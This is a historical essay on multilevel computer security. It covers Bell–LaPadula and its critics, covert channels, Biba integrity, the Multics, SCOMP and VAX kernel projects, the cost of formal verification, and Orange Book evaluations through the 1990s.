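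Two years later McLean challenged the definition with an imaginary computer called System Z. When a user requests any kind of access to any object, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, adds the permission to the matrix and grants the request. Because all levels are then equal, no access reads up or writes down, and the matrix contains the required permission. Every state therefore passes all three tests, even though any user can read any file.

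Some readers replied that the model implicitly included the principle of tranquility, under which levels do not change while an object is in use. McLean answered that the 1976 version did not mention tranquility and that one of its example rules violated the principle. He concluded that a definition of security must restrict how a system moves between states as well as the states themselves.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model covered three aspects of security and had never been presented as covering them all. His first volume had included strong tranquility, which forbids any change to an object's level. The later rules followed a weaker form, in which only an authorised subject could request a change. He also described a computer that would need something like System Z's rule. Forward observers might carry it into the field and, when about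 to be captured, have it overwrite every file and then mark everything unclassified. A designer could allow this action or add a rule against it.

Bell's example also shows that the model leaves out the contents of files. The state records only who has which file open and at what level, so a machine that wipes its files before lowering their labels looks the same in the model as one that doesn't. Bell was right that the mathematics contained no serious error, but McLean had the stronger case about how people were using it, because the government's later evaluation criteria described the star property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising data. That is true only if something else controls changes of level, and deciding who may change a level is a policy question.

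### Covert channels and undecidability

Other problems came from the machines and would have arisen under almost any secrecy rule. The worst was the covert channel, a way of passing information through a part of the system not intended for communication. Lampson introduced the term in the open literature in 1973, in a paper about customers of commercial computing services, although defence specialists already knew of the problem.

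MacKenzie and Pottinger give an example that uses a file lock. Most shared systems stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. In the example, a Trojan horse running at Top Secret and a partner program running with no clearance both have access to the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse may read the file, because reading down is allowed. It opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. At agreed moments the partner tries to write to the file, and it records a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the write succeeds.

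Neither program breaks a rule. If they managed ten signals a second, sending a document of 1,000 eight-bit characters would take a little over 13 minutes.

The model does not cover this because the lock isn't one of its objects. If a designer labeled the lock Unclassified and applied the star property to it, a Top Secret program could not set it, but other people could then change a file while that program was reading it. Programs that share a machine can usually affect one another in other observable ways too. In practice, designers could not remove every such channel from a machine that people still wanted to share.

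In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved a mathematical limit on checking the security of systems in which commands can create new subjects and objects and pass permissions between them. No general procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a given permission could ever end up in a cell of the access matrix where it does not belong. This is because the matrix can simulate the working memory of any computer program, and no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

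This ruled out a universal tool for checking permission schemes, but people could still prove particular systems safe, and a general check does exist for systems with sufficiently simple commands. The result also gave designers a reason to use mandatory rules as well as the matrix. Comparing two levels is easy, and as long as the levels stay fixed, a user with no clearance cannot open a Secret file, no matter how permissions spread.

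### Trusted subjects and the Military Message Experiment

Military work sometimes requires information to move from a higher classification to a lower one. MITRE encountered this need while building the PDP-11/45 kernel, and, as Bell later wrote, the original star property proved too simple.

The usual example is the print spooler, which takes users' documents and queues them for the printers. To handle Top Secret documents, it has to run at Top Secret. The star property then stops it from adding anything to the queue for a Secret or unclassified printer, even when the document is unclassified. An installation could run a separate printing system for each level, but that would bring back some of the duplication that multilevel systems were supposed to end. Backup and network programs have similar difficulties.

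Bell and LaPadula responded by exempting some programs, which they called trusted subjects, from the star property in their final model. The designer has to show by other means that these programs never mix information from different levels. Every trusted subject is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the kernel. This made the kernel's small size less of an advantage and added to the work of formally proving a system secure.

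The Military Message Experiment tested how people coped with such rules. In the late 1970s, staff at the headquarters of the Pacific command in Hawaii used an experimental electronic message system called SIGMA. It ran on an ordinary operating system, but its designers built the user interface as though it ran on a security kernel. A message might be Secret as a whole and still contain unclassified paragraphs. Copying one of those paragraphs into an unclassified reply is harmless, and officers did it all the time on paper, but a kernel that labels whole files would treat it as a write-down. SIGMA therefore asked users to confirm actions that could move information to a lower level. Many users routinely approved these requests without understanding what they were confirming.

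A confirmation that people give automatically provides little protection, because a Trojan horse can trigger the same request. Approval prompts for AI agents have the same weakness if they appear too often. SIGMA's users had trouble because the rule treated a message as a single object while they worked with its paragraphs, and better hardware would not have helped with that.

In a survey of formal models, Landwehr (1981) wrote that designers must first decide what "secure" means for their particular needs. Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and McLean, all at the Naval Research Laboratory, followed this advice in a 1984 model for military message systems, which gave certain users an explicit role that let them downgrade information. McLean later suggested that security might have no single definition, only a family of related ones for different kinds of work. That would make models more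 useful to the people working under them, but evaluators would have to examine a new definition for each application.

### Biba's integrity rules

The Bell–LaPadula model restricts who can learn information but offers little protection against bad data. Under the star property, a program with no clearance may append to a Top Secret file as long as the access matrix allows it, because the information is moving to a higher level. The program could add false aircraft ranges to a war plan that it cannot read.

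Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, developed a companion set of rules in the mid-1970s. He gave each subject and object an integrity level, based on how trustworthy it is, and reversed the secrecy rules. In the strict version, a subject may not read an object of lower integrity or write to one of higher integrity. For example, a program that controls payments could not read a file from a stranger, and a program running on the stranger's behalf could not alter the payment records. Biba's rules limit what untrusted input can influence, which is also the central concern with prompt injection.

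Biba also described a less strict version in which a subject may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least reliable object it has read. This reverses ADEPT-50's high-water mark and has a similar drawback. Levels drift downwards, and a program that has read one unreliable file can no longer update anything more reliable than that file.

Either version needs exceptions, because useful programs have to accept input from people they have no reason to trust. Another trusted subject must inspect that input and raise its level. Anyone who wanted to use Biba's rules also had to invent a system for marking how reliable a document was, whereas Bell and LaPadula could take their levels from the armed forces, which had been stamping documents Secret and Top Secret for decades.

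## Three attempts to build a provably secure system

By 1976 the Air Force's researchers had a design principle, a mathematical model and a small demonstration kernel, but no secure computer that an office could buy. Over the next fourteen years, engineers tried to build one from Multics, a Honeywell minicomputer called SCOMP and Digital Equipment's VAX computers. Multics and SCOMP earned government security ratings. Digital cancelled the VAX project before the system went on sale.

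### From a model to a proof

The rules of the Bell–LaPadula model fit on a page or two, while a working kernel runs to thousands of lines of code. To connect the two, researchers planned to write a formal specification, which describes in logical notation what each kernel function does and when it denies a request. A design proof would show that no function in the specification could break the model's rules, and a code proof would show that the program matched the specification.

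The specification of a function that opens a file for reading might allow it to return a descriptor only if the user's clearance dominates the file's classification. A design proof confirms that this condition prevents reading up. If the programmer then compares the clearance with the wrong file's label, the design proof still holds, but the kernel leaks information. Only a code proof, a careful reading of the code, or a test that happened to trigger the mistake would catch it.

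Proof appealed to the military because it could cover every possible input, including attacks that no tester had imagined. It also promised to settle disagreements among specialists that testing had left open, such as how easily an intruder could defeat ADEPT-50's controls. By 1972, proof was already a busy academic field, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

### Multics and Project Guardian

MIT's designers had not built Multics for classified work. CTSS had shown them that users were very eager to share programs and data, so they wanted Multics to allow as much sharing as possible while letting owners control it. Van Vleck quotes a 1965 paper on the supervisor as saying that Multics did not protect, and was not meant to protect, against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage."

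The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon needed more than that, though less than the Military Airlift Command did. It wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Schell started a project to add military labels to Multics. A Honeywell office in Minneapolis helped pay for it because it hoped to sell computers to the centre. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) also contributed because it wanted to show that the military was using its research.

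The new controls enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules in addition to the owners' access lists. The programmers did nothing about timing channels, which are covert channels where one program signals to another by changing how long the other has to wait.

Multics now had mandatory access control but no security kernel. Its most privileged layer, ring 0, contained about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, mostly written in PL/I. Trusted processes outside ring 0 contained another 10,000. Some code was in ring 0 only for speed, such as the linker, which ring 0 itself never used. Security code was so mixed with ordinary code that nobody could realistically verify it.

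In 1975 Schell launched Project Guardian to rebuild Multics around a kernel, with teams from Honeywell, MIT and MITRE. The MIT group built trial versions that moved functions out of ring 0, one at a time. Van Vleck reports that these changes looked likely to halve the size of ring 0 but would have made the system noticeably slower. The Multics developers would have had to do substantial further work to fix the speed, and there were no resources for it.

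Schell had pieced the budget together from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. Lipner recounts that some senior Air Force executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully backed the project. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a problem the whole Department of Defense shared. The arrangements had collapsed by 1976, the year the Pentagon told Schell's division to stop its security research.

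Work on the kernel-based Multics ended early in the design phase, so nobody found out whether a ring 0 of about 22,000 lines could run fast enough or be verified. George Jelen of the National Security Agency wrote in 1985 that the department had struggled to recover from the funding gap.

### Multics under evaluation

Honeywell submitted Multics for a government rating without the new kernel. Formal evaluation began in December 1982, eight months before the Orange Book came out. Honeywell was aiming for class B2, which required labels and a documented structure but no formal proof. The next class up would have required the restructuring that Project Guardian had planned.

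Most people involved expected Multics to pass easily, because it had served as the example of a B2 system when the criteria were written. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert consulting for the evaluators, was confident that penetration testing would find nothing serious. The team spent a day listing possible flaws, and that evening Sibert wrote a working attack on one of them.

The attack used links, which are directory entries that point to a file elsewhere. A link could hold a path name of up to 168 characters. Sibert filled those characters with data that looked like a genuine directory entry and got the supervisor to accept it, which let him create his own entry point into ring 0. Another flaw was in a routine that took a ring number from the caller and used it as an index into a table. The routine rejected numbers that were too low but not numbers that were too high, so a caller could supply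 a large number and write to protected memory beyond the end of the table.

The tests ran from February to July 1984. According to the official figures Van Vleck gives, the team generated 106 flaw hypotheses, explored 84 and confirmed 70. A quarter of those, about 17, were exploitable. Sibert, writing from memory, counts about a dozen minor bugs and five critical flaws, each of which would have given an attacker control of the whole system. None of the 70 was a design error, and Honeywell corrected all but the trivial flaws in the release under evaluation.

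Sibert estimates the effort at one to two person-years. In the 1974 study, forging a user's identity took 15 hours. Multics had probably become harder to break, although the evaluators also had a larger task, because they were searching the whole system while the earlier team needed only one weakness of each kind.

The team also found more routines that checked a user's data and then read it again, eleven years after MIT's researchers had searched the supervisor for the same mistake. The newer hardware had not solved this, because it checked only whether a program was allowed to access a memory location and could not stop the contents from changing afterwards.

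Missing features caused more trouble than these flaws. Multics did not properly record successful accesses to files or separate administrators' roles. It lacked functional tests for its security features, and its design documents were incomplete. Sibert recalls that Honeywell was less pleased to hear about these gaps than about the bugs, because the system had done well without the missing features.

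One of the gaps was between Multics and the Bell–LaPadula model. Bell, then at the National Security Agency, found nothing in the paperwork that connected the design documents to the model they cited. He volunteered to write a cross-reference that matched each function to one or more of the model's rules. The Multics developers replied that some of the functions he listed were not visible from outside the trusted computing base and that he had left out others that were. They exchanged drafts until both sides agreed. The cross-reference did part of what a formal specification was supposed to do, but by hand and without proof.

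Covert channels took more work. One developer wrote a program that sent data from Top Secret down to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, or roughly 110 bits a second, which is fast enough to send a document of 1,000 eight-bit characters in about 73 seconds. Another developer wrote a program that slowed Multics down whenever it detected someone using certain known channels. This reduced the leak but also slowed the machine for everyone else.

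In summer 1985, functional tests found about 72 more flaws, most harmless. Multics received its B2 rating on 1 September 1985, 33 months after the evaluation began. It took that long partly because nobody on the team worked on a single system full time. Sibert adds that the evaluators made many compromises to finish and relied on Honeywell's promises of further testing and documentation.

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* appeared on 1 June 1986. Honeywell cancelled Multics the same month and closed the laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that developed it, so the promised work never happened. Honeywell's computer division in Phoenix had opposed the B2 project because it saw Multics as a threat to its own planned successor to GCOS. Designers at Bull, the French company that took over the business, began a replacement that aimed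 for a rating one class higher, but Bull cancelled it in 1988. The last site running Multics shut down in 2000.

### SCOMP

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, began as part of Project Guardian. Schell's plan called for a secure minicomputer to replace the machine that connected the Multics mainframe to users' terminals. The minicomputer had a narrow job and its own small kernel, so a full proof of its design looked feasible. After Guardian collapsed, Stephen Walker, who ran computer security research at ARPA, found money to continue the work. Honeywell's government contracting organisation then turned SCOMP into a standalone computer with an operating system similar to Unix.

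The hardware was a standard Honeywell minicomputer with an added security module and a modified processor. The processor obtained its descriptors from the module, so the machine checked access in hardware, as the Anderson panel had favoured. The software kernel contained about 10,000 lines of Pascal. Roughly 10,000 more lines, written in C, ran outside the kernel in programs that users also had to trust, so the code that needed to be correct was about twice the size of the kernel.

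Honeywell's team wrote a formal specification and proved that it followed the military's rules. The work was slow. The proof tools often could not process a complicated specification, and people had to finish much of the analysis by hand. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) described SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with formal verification. The trusted programs around the kernel were harder to verify. *Trusted Software Verification* (1985), a study of SCOMP, explains that researchers had concentrated on kernels and knew much less about how to verify anything else.

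SCOMP was the first system to receive an A1 rating, the highest in the Orange Book. Histories disagree about the date. MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985, and the final report (Padilla and Benzel, *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*) is dated 23 September 1985. But Lipner's yearly totals of completed evaluations add up only if SCOMP was rated in 1984. The earlier year is more likely, because a final report could come out long after a rating; the one for Multics came out nine months after.

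On that dating, SCOMP took about nine years from the start of the project in 1975 to its rating. Honeywell asked for an evaluation in the summer of 1982, so the evaluation took up about the last two years. The rating also had limits. Padilla and Benzel wrote that the developers had corrected every implementation flaw found in testing, but they did not guarantee that there were no others, and a proof of the design could not have supported such a guarantee.

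Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even. When it considered moving SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5 percent more customers than B3, the class below. At the original's sales level, that would have meant one or two extra machines. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

The product lasted much longer than Multics. In 2014 the defence company BAE Systems still sold a descendant of SCOMP's operating system, which Lipner calls the only survivor of the high-security products. A small group of buyers could keep such a system on the market, but they did not give Honeywell a reason to pay for another proof.

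### Why proof was slow

SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. Its researchers specified a whole operating system because they thought a kernel would tie them to one security model. The formal specification filled 400 pages. They worked hard to show that the specification followed the Bell–LaPadula rules and a similar set of rules for integrity, and did some work on proving the code correct. After seven years, they admitted in their report that the initials might as well stand for "potentially secure operating system".

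In the late 1970s, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel for running Unix securely on a PDP-11, concentrating on the lowest-level code. The developers maintained that they could have finished with enough resources, and they may have been right, but they had verified only 35 to 40 percent of the kernel when the work stopped.

The best evidence on how fast code could be verified comes from the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines. Its developers did complete a code proof, using Gypsy, a system from the University of Texas. Judging by that project, a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

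Applying the same rate to the kernels gives a rough estimate of the effort that proving their code would have taken. The table assumes 220 working days a year and effort proportional to code length.

| Code | Approximate size | Person-years at 6 lines a day | Person-years at 2 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface | 4,000 lines | 3 | 9 |
| SCOMP kernel | 10,000 lines | 8 | 23 |
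| Multics ring 0, if halved | 22,000 lines | 17 | 50 |
| Multics ring 0 in 1974 | 44,000 lines | 33 | 100 |
| VAX security kernel | 50,000 statements | 38 | 114 |

These estimates are rough because they rest on one project. Larger programs may also have needed more work per line because their parts interact in more ways. Even so, a company with a few specialists could not have verified the larger kernels within the life of a product. The Orange Book required proof only of the design, even at A1.

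The tools needed a specialist to choose the invariants, properties that remain true after every step, and to guide the software through the proof. A specification needed enough detail to make the proof meaningful, but not so much that nobody could complete it. Clark Weissman's team at the System Development Corporation found that it had to write and prove a specification about three times to get this balance right.

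His company had learned this on Autodin II, a planned packet-switching network for the Department of Defense. In late 1976 the department awarded the contract to a team that promised a security kernel and formal verification. The request for proposals had not properly defined either, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network achieved certification two and a half years late. In 1982 the department cancelled it over worries about cost and survivability, and revived a rival plan that added encryption to a more ordinary network.

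Autodin II's specification also drifted away from its program. Most programmers could not follow the formal notation, so the company had mathematicians write the specification separately. Weissman described the specification and the code as being in a race, which the code won. Programmers changed the design without updating its description, and eventually the mathematicians were writing the formal specification from the code. A mistake copied from the code might still make the proof fail, but the specification could no longer guide the people writing the program.

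Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, thought this made design proof close to worthless. In 1985 they criticized projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specification, calling the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He thought the quickest gains came from finding design flaws.

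The Multics results support Boyer and Moore. All 70 flaws confirmed in the penetration test were in the implementation, so a design proof would not have found them. But the Multics design was old and much studied, and Neumann's argument is stronger for a new design. Most projects also had the resources to prove only the design.

Better organisation reduced the drift. Weissman's company began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network. This time it taught the programmers formal notation and had the mathematicians check design documents and code for quality, and the mathematicians found many problems early. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

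Even then, the proof covered only part of Blacker. The system also encrypted messages, and the team had no working example of a formal specification for that kind of design. They judged that proving both parts was beyond the state of the art, so they left the encryption out of the proof. The Bell–LaPadula model was also awkward to apply to the rest, because it is not always clear what counts as a subject or an object in a network.

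### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment conceived its secure system in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favourable. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes what the company chose to build as a high-assurance virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each can run its own operating system, and the monitor controls what passes between them. Customers could in principle keep using large, unverified operating systems and rely on the monitor to keep classified data apart.

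To keep trap doors out of the kernel, Digital locked the development computer in a cage inside a laboratory that only the kernel's developers could enter, and did not connect it to the company's network. A research prototype was running by 1984, but full field testing did not begin until late 1989.

By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in MITRE's demonstration kernel. The kernel also included Biba's integrity rules, which nobody ever used. Its formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never completed it. Lipner, who managed the group, said later that they had never properly connected the formal work to the system's development. The developers still believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and they reported that the field test had gone very well.

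The computers the system was designed for were by then near the end of their life, and were slower and more expensive than Digital's newer models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many of those customers were also replacing time-sharing computers with workstations. Digital planned to address all of this, but networking and graphics would each have made development and evaluation more expensive. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

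The people who built the kernel disagreed about whether it could have sold. Paul Karger, who had broken into Multics with Schell in the 1970s, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. They also blamed American export rules, which would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. Lipner, who canceled the product, said that the market was too small and that shipping it would have left Digital with an unprofitable line to support.

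SCOMP's sales and weak government demand both support Lipner's view. Agencies would ask for strong security in a tender and then waive the requirement. But Karger's group may have been right that buyers existed for a secure VAX with up-to-date hardware and a network connection. Digital did not have that machine to sell in 1990, and nobody could be sure that those buyers would still be there once it did.

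### Technical difficulty, funding and ageing hardware

Project Guardian lost its funding before anyone had reached its hardest technical problems. With more money in 1976, the MIT and Honeywell teams could have worked on the speed of the smaller ring 0, but they would then have faced the verification problem that delayed everyone else. SCOMP took about nine years, even though its kernel was less than half the size of that ring 0. The break in funding explains only some of those years, because ARPA soon took over SCOMP.

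Technical difficulty better explains UCLA's unfinished proof and much of the time Digital took between its prototype and its field test. Autodin II's problems arose partly because the proof was hard and partly because the department had signed a contract without settling what the supplier was supposed to prove.

Changes in hardware hurt the slowest projects most. Digital's kernel took eight years to go from an idea to a full field test, and by then the computers it was meant for were outdated. Neumann saw the same problem in evaluation generally. He said that by the time evaluators had finished with a system, its maker had moved on by three or four versions.

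The government's rules for proof tools made this worse. Developers of officially endorsed tools had to convert them to run on Multics, just as other programmers were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Walker complained that the conversions used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

Keeping a rating was expensive too. After 1985, every change to Multics' security software had to pass a second audit by specially trained reviewers and a new round of security tests, in addition to the normal checks. The reviewers found only minor problems, but Honeywell had to pay for every review, an expense that competitors with unrated systems avoided.

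## The Orange Book and the evaluation of commercial products, 1979–2014

In the late 1970s the Department of Defense moved away from commissioning secure computers and began planning to rate the ones manufacturers already sold. It published its criteria, the Orange Book, in 1983, and the first products received ratings a year later. Officials expected manufacturers to start in the lower classes and move up, but very few did. By 2014 the American government had decided that evaluating whole operating systems was not worth the cost.

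### Walker's change of plan

The Anderson panel had assumed that the military would get secure computers the way it got other new technology. After the research, the military would publish a request for proposals, and suppliers would build what it asked for. Lipner, who sat on the panel, was later surprised by how little it had written about the commercial computer industry, which treated the government as one customer among many. In the late 1970s the Advanced Research Projects Agency was funding at least four secure operating systems, including SCOMP and the UCLA kernel. Government research contractors were building all of them, and nobody had worked out how the results would get into the products that ordinary offices bought.

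Stephen Walker, who had found the money to keep SCOMP going, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and pushed for a different approach, in which the government would specify what a secure product had to do, manufacturers would build such products for all their customers, and an evaluation centre would judge the results. Lipner could not establish exactly when or why Walker changed course. Walker does not mention the change in his oral history. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's main author, traced it to a 1977 workshop on computer auditing, but the workshop's report doesn't explicitly call for evaluating commercial products.

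Whatever the origin of the plan to evaluate commercial products, both buyers and sellers had reasons to accept it. According to Van Vleck, the Air Force already preferred off-the-shelf products because it expected them to be cheaper and to benefit from improvements made for other customers. Manufacturers did not welcome government ratings, but they preferred them to building to government specifications.

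Walker's programme, the Computer Security Initiative, began in 1977 according to the Orange Book and in 1978 according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. In July 1979 the Initiative started a series of seminars for manufacturers, researchers and officials, which grew into an annual conference that lasted until 2000. It also arranged informal technical meetings between military specialists and the manufacturers' security teams.

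### The National Security Agency and the National Bureau of Standards

The National Security Agency (NSA) was the obvious place for an evaluation centre because it already protected the government's classified communications. It did so by giving chosen firms detailed instructions under strict secrecy. Walker, however, wanted computer manufacturers to add security to the ordinary products they sold to everyone, so he thought they would have to be persuaded.

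Walker first proposed a largely independent office inside the NSA, without success. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan for a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce that advised federal agencies on buying computers. That August he explained the plan to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. By Walker's account, which MacKenzie and Pottinger report, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop it. Inman then calmed down and offered to support a centre inside the NSA, as Walker had first proposed, and accepted Walker's condition that it should not work the way communications security did. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed most of this in private with Walker's boss, Gerald Dineen.

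The Department of Defense Computer Security Center opened in January 1981, with Roger Schell as deputy director and an initial staff of about 35. A directive of October 1982 made it a separate entity within the NSA, but it did not stay separate. In 1985 the centre became the National Computer Security Center, and the NSA merged its computer security and communications security work. In 1990 the NSA also absorbed the centre's research and evaluation functions.

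### Drafting the criteria

MITRE had started writing criteria before the centre existed. In October 1979 Grace Nibaldi proposed seven levels, with level 0 for unevaluated products. Levels 2 and above required mandatory access control. Level 4 required a proof of the design, and level 5 extended the proof to the source code. At level 6, evaluators would also analyse the compiler's machine code output. Nibaldi thought the hardware should eventually have a proof too, but did not expect anyone to manage this in the 1980s.

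The next public draft, the Blue Book of May 1982, was more lenient toward existing products. It added a second class without mandatory access control, because most commercial systems had none. It still included a top class, A2, for systems with verified code. But specialists could verify only a few lines a day, and the published version replaced A2 with a speculative section on what might come after A1.

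The drafters also changed their minds about B1, the lowest class with mandatory access control. The Blue Book required B1 systems to label their data but did not require the star property, so a Trojan horse could still have copied a secret into an unclassified file. The final version restored the rule. Lipner remembers that the drafters wanted application programmers to be able to treat labels the same way on every system that had them. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they assumed that manufacturers would learn on B1 systems and then move to B2 and above, where the staff expected the interesting work to be.

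For each class, the Blue Book gave examples of real or planned systems. They included Unix (C1), three add-on security packages for IBM mainframes (C2), and Project Guardian's unfinished version of Multics (B3). The centre dropped the examples from later drafts, so evaluators had to interpret the general wording without real systems to compare it with.

The centre published the Orange Book in August 1983, almost four years after Nibaldi's proposal. The Department of Defense reissued it with some revisions in December 1985 as a standard that all its branches had to use.

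### The classes from D to A1

Each class included everything required by the one below it.

| Class | Features it added | Assurance it added |
|---|---|---|
| D: Minimal protection | None | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1: Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their own files | Tests of the security features and basic documents |
| C2: Controlled access protection | Finer control over access, a log of each user's actions, clearing of storage before reuse | Little beyond C1 |
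| B1: Labeled security protection | Classification labels and mandatory access control | An informal model of the policy; removal of flaws found in testing |
| B2: Structured protection | Mandatory access control over everything in the system; a trusted path for logging in; separate roles for operators and administrators | A formal model of the policy, a clearly structured trusted computing base and a search for covert channels |
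| B3: Security domains | A security administrator, alarms for suspicious events and recovery procedures | A trusted computing base small enough to analyse, with non-essential code removed |
| A1: Verified design | None | A formal specification and design proof; secure delivery to customers |

Only systems rated B3 or higher had to meet all three of the Anderson panel's requirements for a reference monitor. C1 and C2 were for offices where everyone on the system could see the same level of data.

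The Orange Book deliberately tied features to assurance. A programme manager who knew nothing about kernels could ask for a B2 system and have some idea of what would arrive. Sellers benefited too. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) pointed out that a short list of classes concentrated demand on a few targets, so a manufacturer could spread its costs over more customers, and evaluators who saw many similar products could work faster.

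A simple device with few features could not earn a high Orange Book rating, however strong the evidence that it worked. Manufacturers also got no credit for features outside the scheme. The Orange Book was mainly about secrecy, so protection against unauthorised changes earned no credit, even though a bank, for example, usually worried more about someone altering its records than about someone reading them.

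The Orange Book set numerical guidelines for covert channels as a compromise between security and performance. It classed a channel as "high" if it carried more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many terminals at the time, and considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings. At one bit a second, a document of 1,000 eight-bit characters would take 8,000 seconds to leak, or a little over two hours. The 110-baud program that a Multics developer wrote during the system's evaluation was just above the upper threshold.

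### How an evaluation worked

A manufacturer could start with a preliminary evaluation, in which the centre gave confidential advice on a product still under development. The formal evaluation began only when the product and its documents were complete. The manufacturer handed over its source code and made its engineers available to answer questions. A team from the government and its research contractors then checked the product against every requirement. The centre published a report and added the product to its Evaluated Products List. A rating did not authorise anyone to put classified data on the product. The official responsible for each site still had to consider its users, building and the data it would hold.

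The guidelines for security testing were fairly modest. For a C-class product, two testers with computer science degrees had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend one to three months testing. An A1 product needed three testers, 25 attacks and three to six months. The whole Multics evaluation took 33 months, so testing was only part of the reason evaluations were slow.

Some of the delay came from disagreements about what the criteria meant. The first surprise came in 1984, when IBM's RACF, one of the add-on packages that the Blue Book had listed for C2, received only a C1. The centre did not explain why in its public records, but people at the time attributed it to the rule on clearing storage. RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones, a weakness like the one that had let a CTSS user search recycled memory for passwords. IBM's engineers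 thought the fix would slow the system too much. A competing package, ACF2, included the fix and received a C2 at about the same time.

IBM could have foreseen that problem from the text, but other requirements were much vaguer. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. The authors had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant by the phrase. The evaluators had not been part of the authors' discussions, and they had to decide, for example, whether it covered the channels that running programs use to send each other messages. If it did, the manufacturer had to add access controls and logging to every such channel. There were similar arguments over whether the login and logging rules applied to operators working in a locked machine room.

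In 1985 the centre opened an online forum on its Multics system so that evaluators and manufacturers could discuss such questions. The forum had collected more than 2,500 entries by 2000. Most were technical, but Lipner finds an adversarial tone in some from the mid and late 1980s. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The centre later set up a formal process for interpreting the criteria, but manufacturers found the process opaque and one-sided.

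Documents were another source of delay. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required little more than two manuals, some test records and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were asking for full design documents even at these levels, because they felt they couldn't judge a system they didn't understand. The request was reasonable, but many manufacturers had no up-to-date design documents. They hired people to write them, and their programmers then ignored the results. The documents may have helped evaluators find problems, but they didn't improve the design of the next version.

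### The count of evaluations and "C2 by '92"

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Subtracting his figures for 1990 from his totals gives the figures for the years after 1990.

| Class | To the end of 1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

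The number of different products was smaller, because manufacturers often submitted new versions of the same one. By 1990 the only general-purpose operating systems that had reached B2 or above were Multics and SCOMP. The other B2 product was a secure local network. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a type of Unix for personal computers, but gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company Walker had founded, instead of continuing to sell it.

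The centre had also expected manufacturers to bring their C2 products back for higher ratings. In the talk *TCSEC*, Smith (2013) examined every evaluation from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few products had ever changed level. Commercial customers had no clearances or classification labels, so mandatory access control was of little use to them. The Military Message Experiment had shown that even military users could struggle with it.

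In the late 1980s the centre lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This reversed the centre's founding directive, under which a product's presence on the list was not supposed to affect purchasing. Military buyers had gradually begun asking for Orange Book features despite the directive.

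Lipner thinks the table suggests that the campaign worked, but the timing doesn't fit neatly. Evaluators completed four evaluations in 1991 and six in 1992, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Long evaluations could explain a two-year delay, since a manufacturer that responded to the policy in 1990 might not have received its rating until 1994. But B1 evaluations grew even more than C2 evaluations after 1990, and B1 was not the campaign's goal. Repeat evaluations account for some of this growth. Digital, for example, had three versions of one product evaluated between 1994 and 1996.

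The policy had more effect on what agencies could buy. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems rated C2, so by then an agency would have had trouble finding a commercial operating system without the rating.

### Late products, small markets and export controls

By the early 1990s, many people in the field thought the market for secure computers had failed. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Highly secure products were late and expensive, so buyers chose cheaper, newer systems. The manufacturer then had fewer customers to share the costs, which raised the price again.

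Evaluation added much more to the price of each machine when the market was small. In the mid-1990s one manufacturer estimated that a B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million. That would add roughly $83,000 to the price of each machine if 30 were sold, about as many as Honeywell sold of the original SCOMP, but $83 if 30,000 were sold.

A rating could also be out of date on the day a customer installed the product. *Computers at Risk* noted that the centre had evaluated all of its rated computers without network software, although many of them were going to be on networks. Adding this unevaluated software formally voided the rating.

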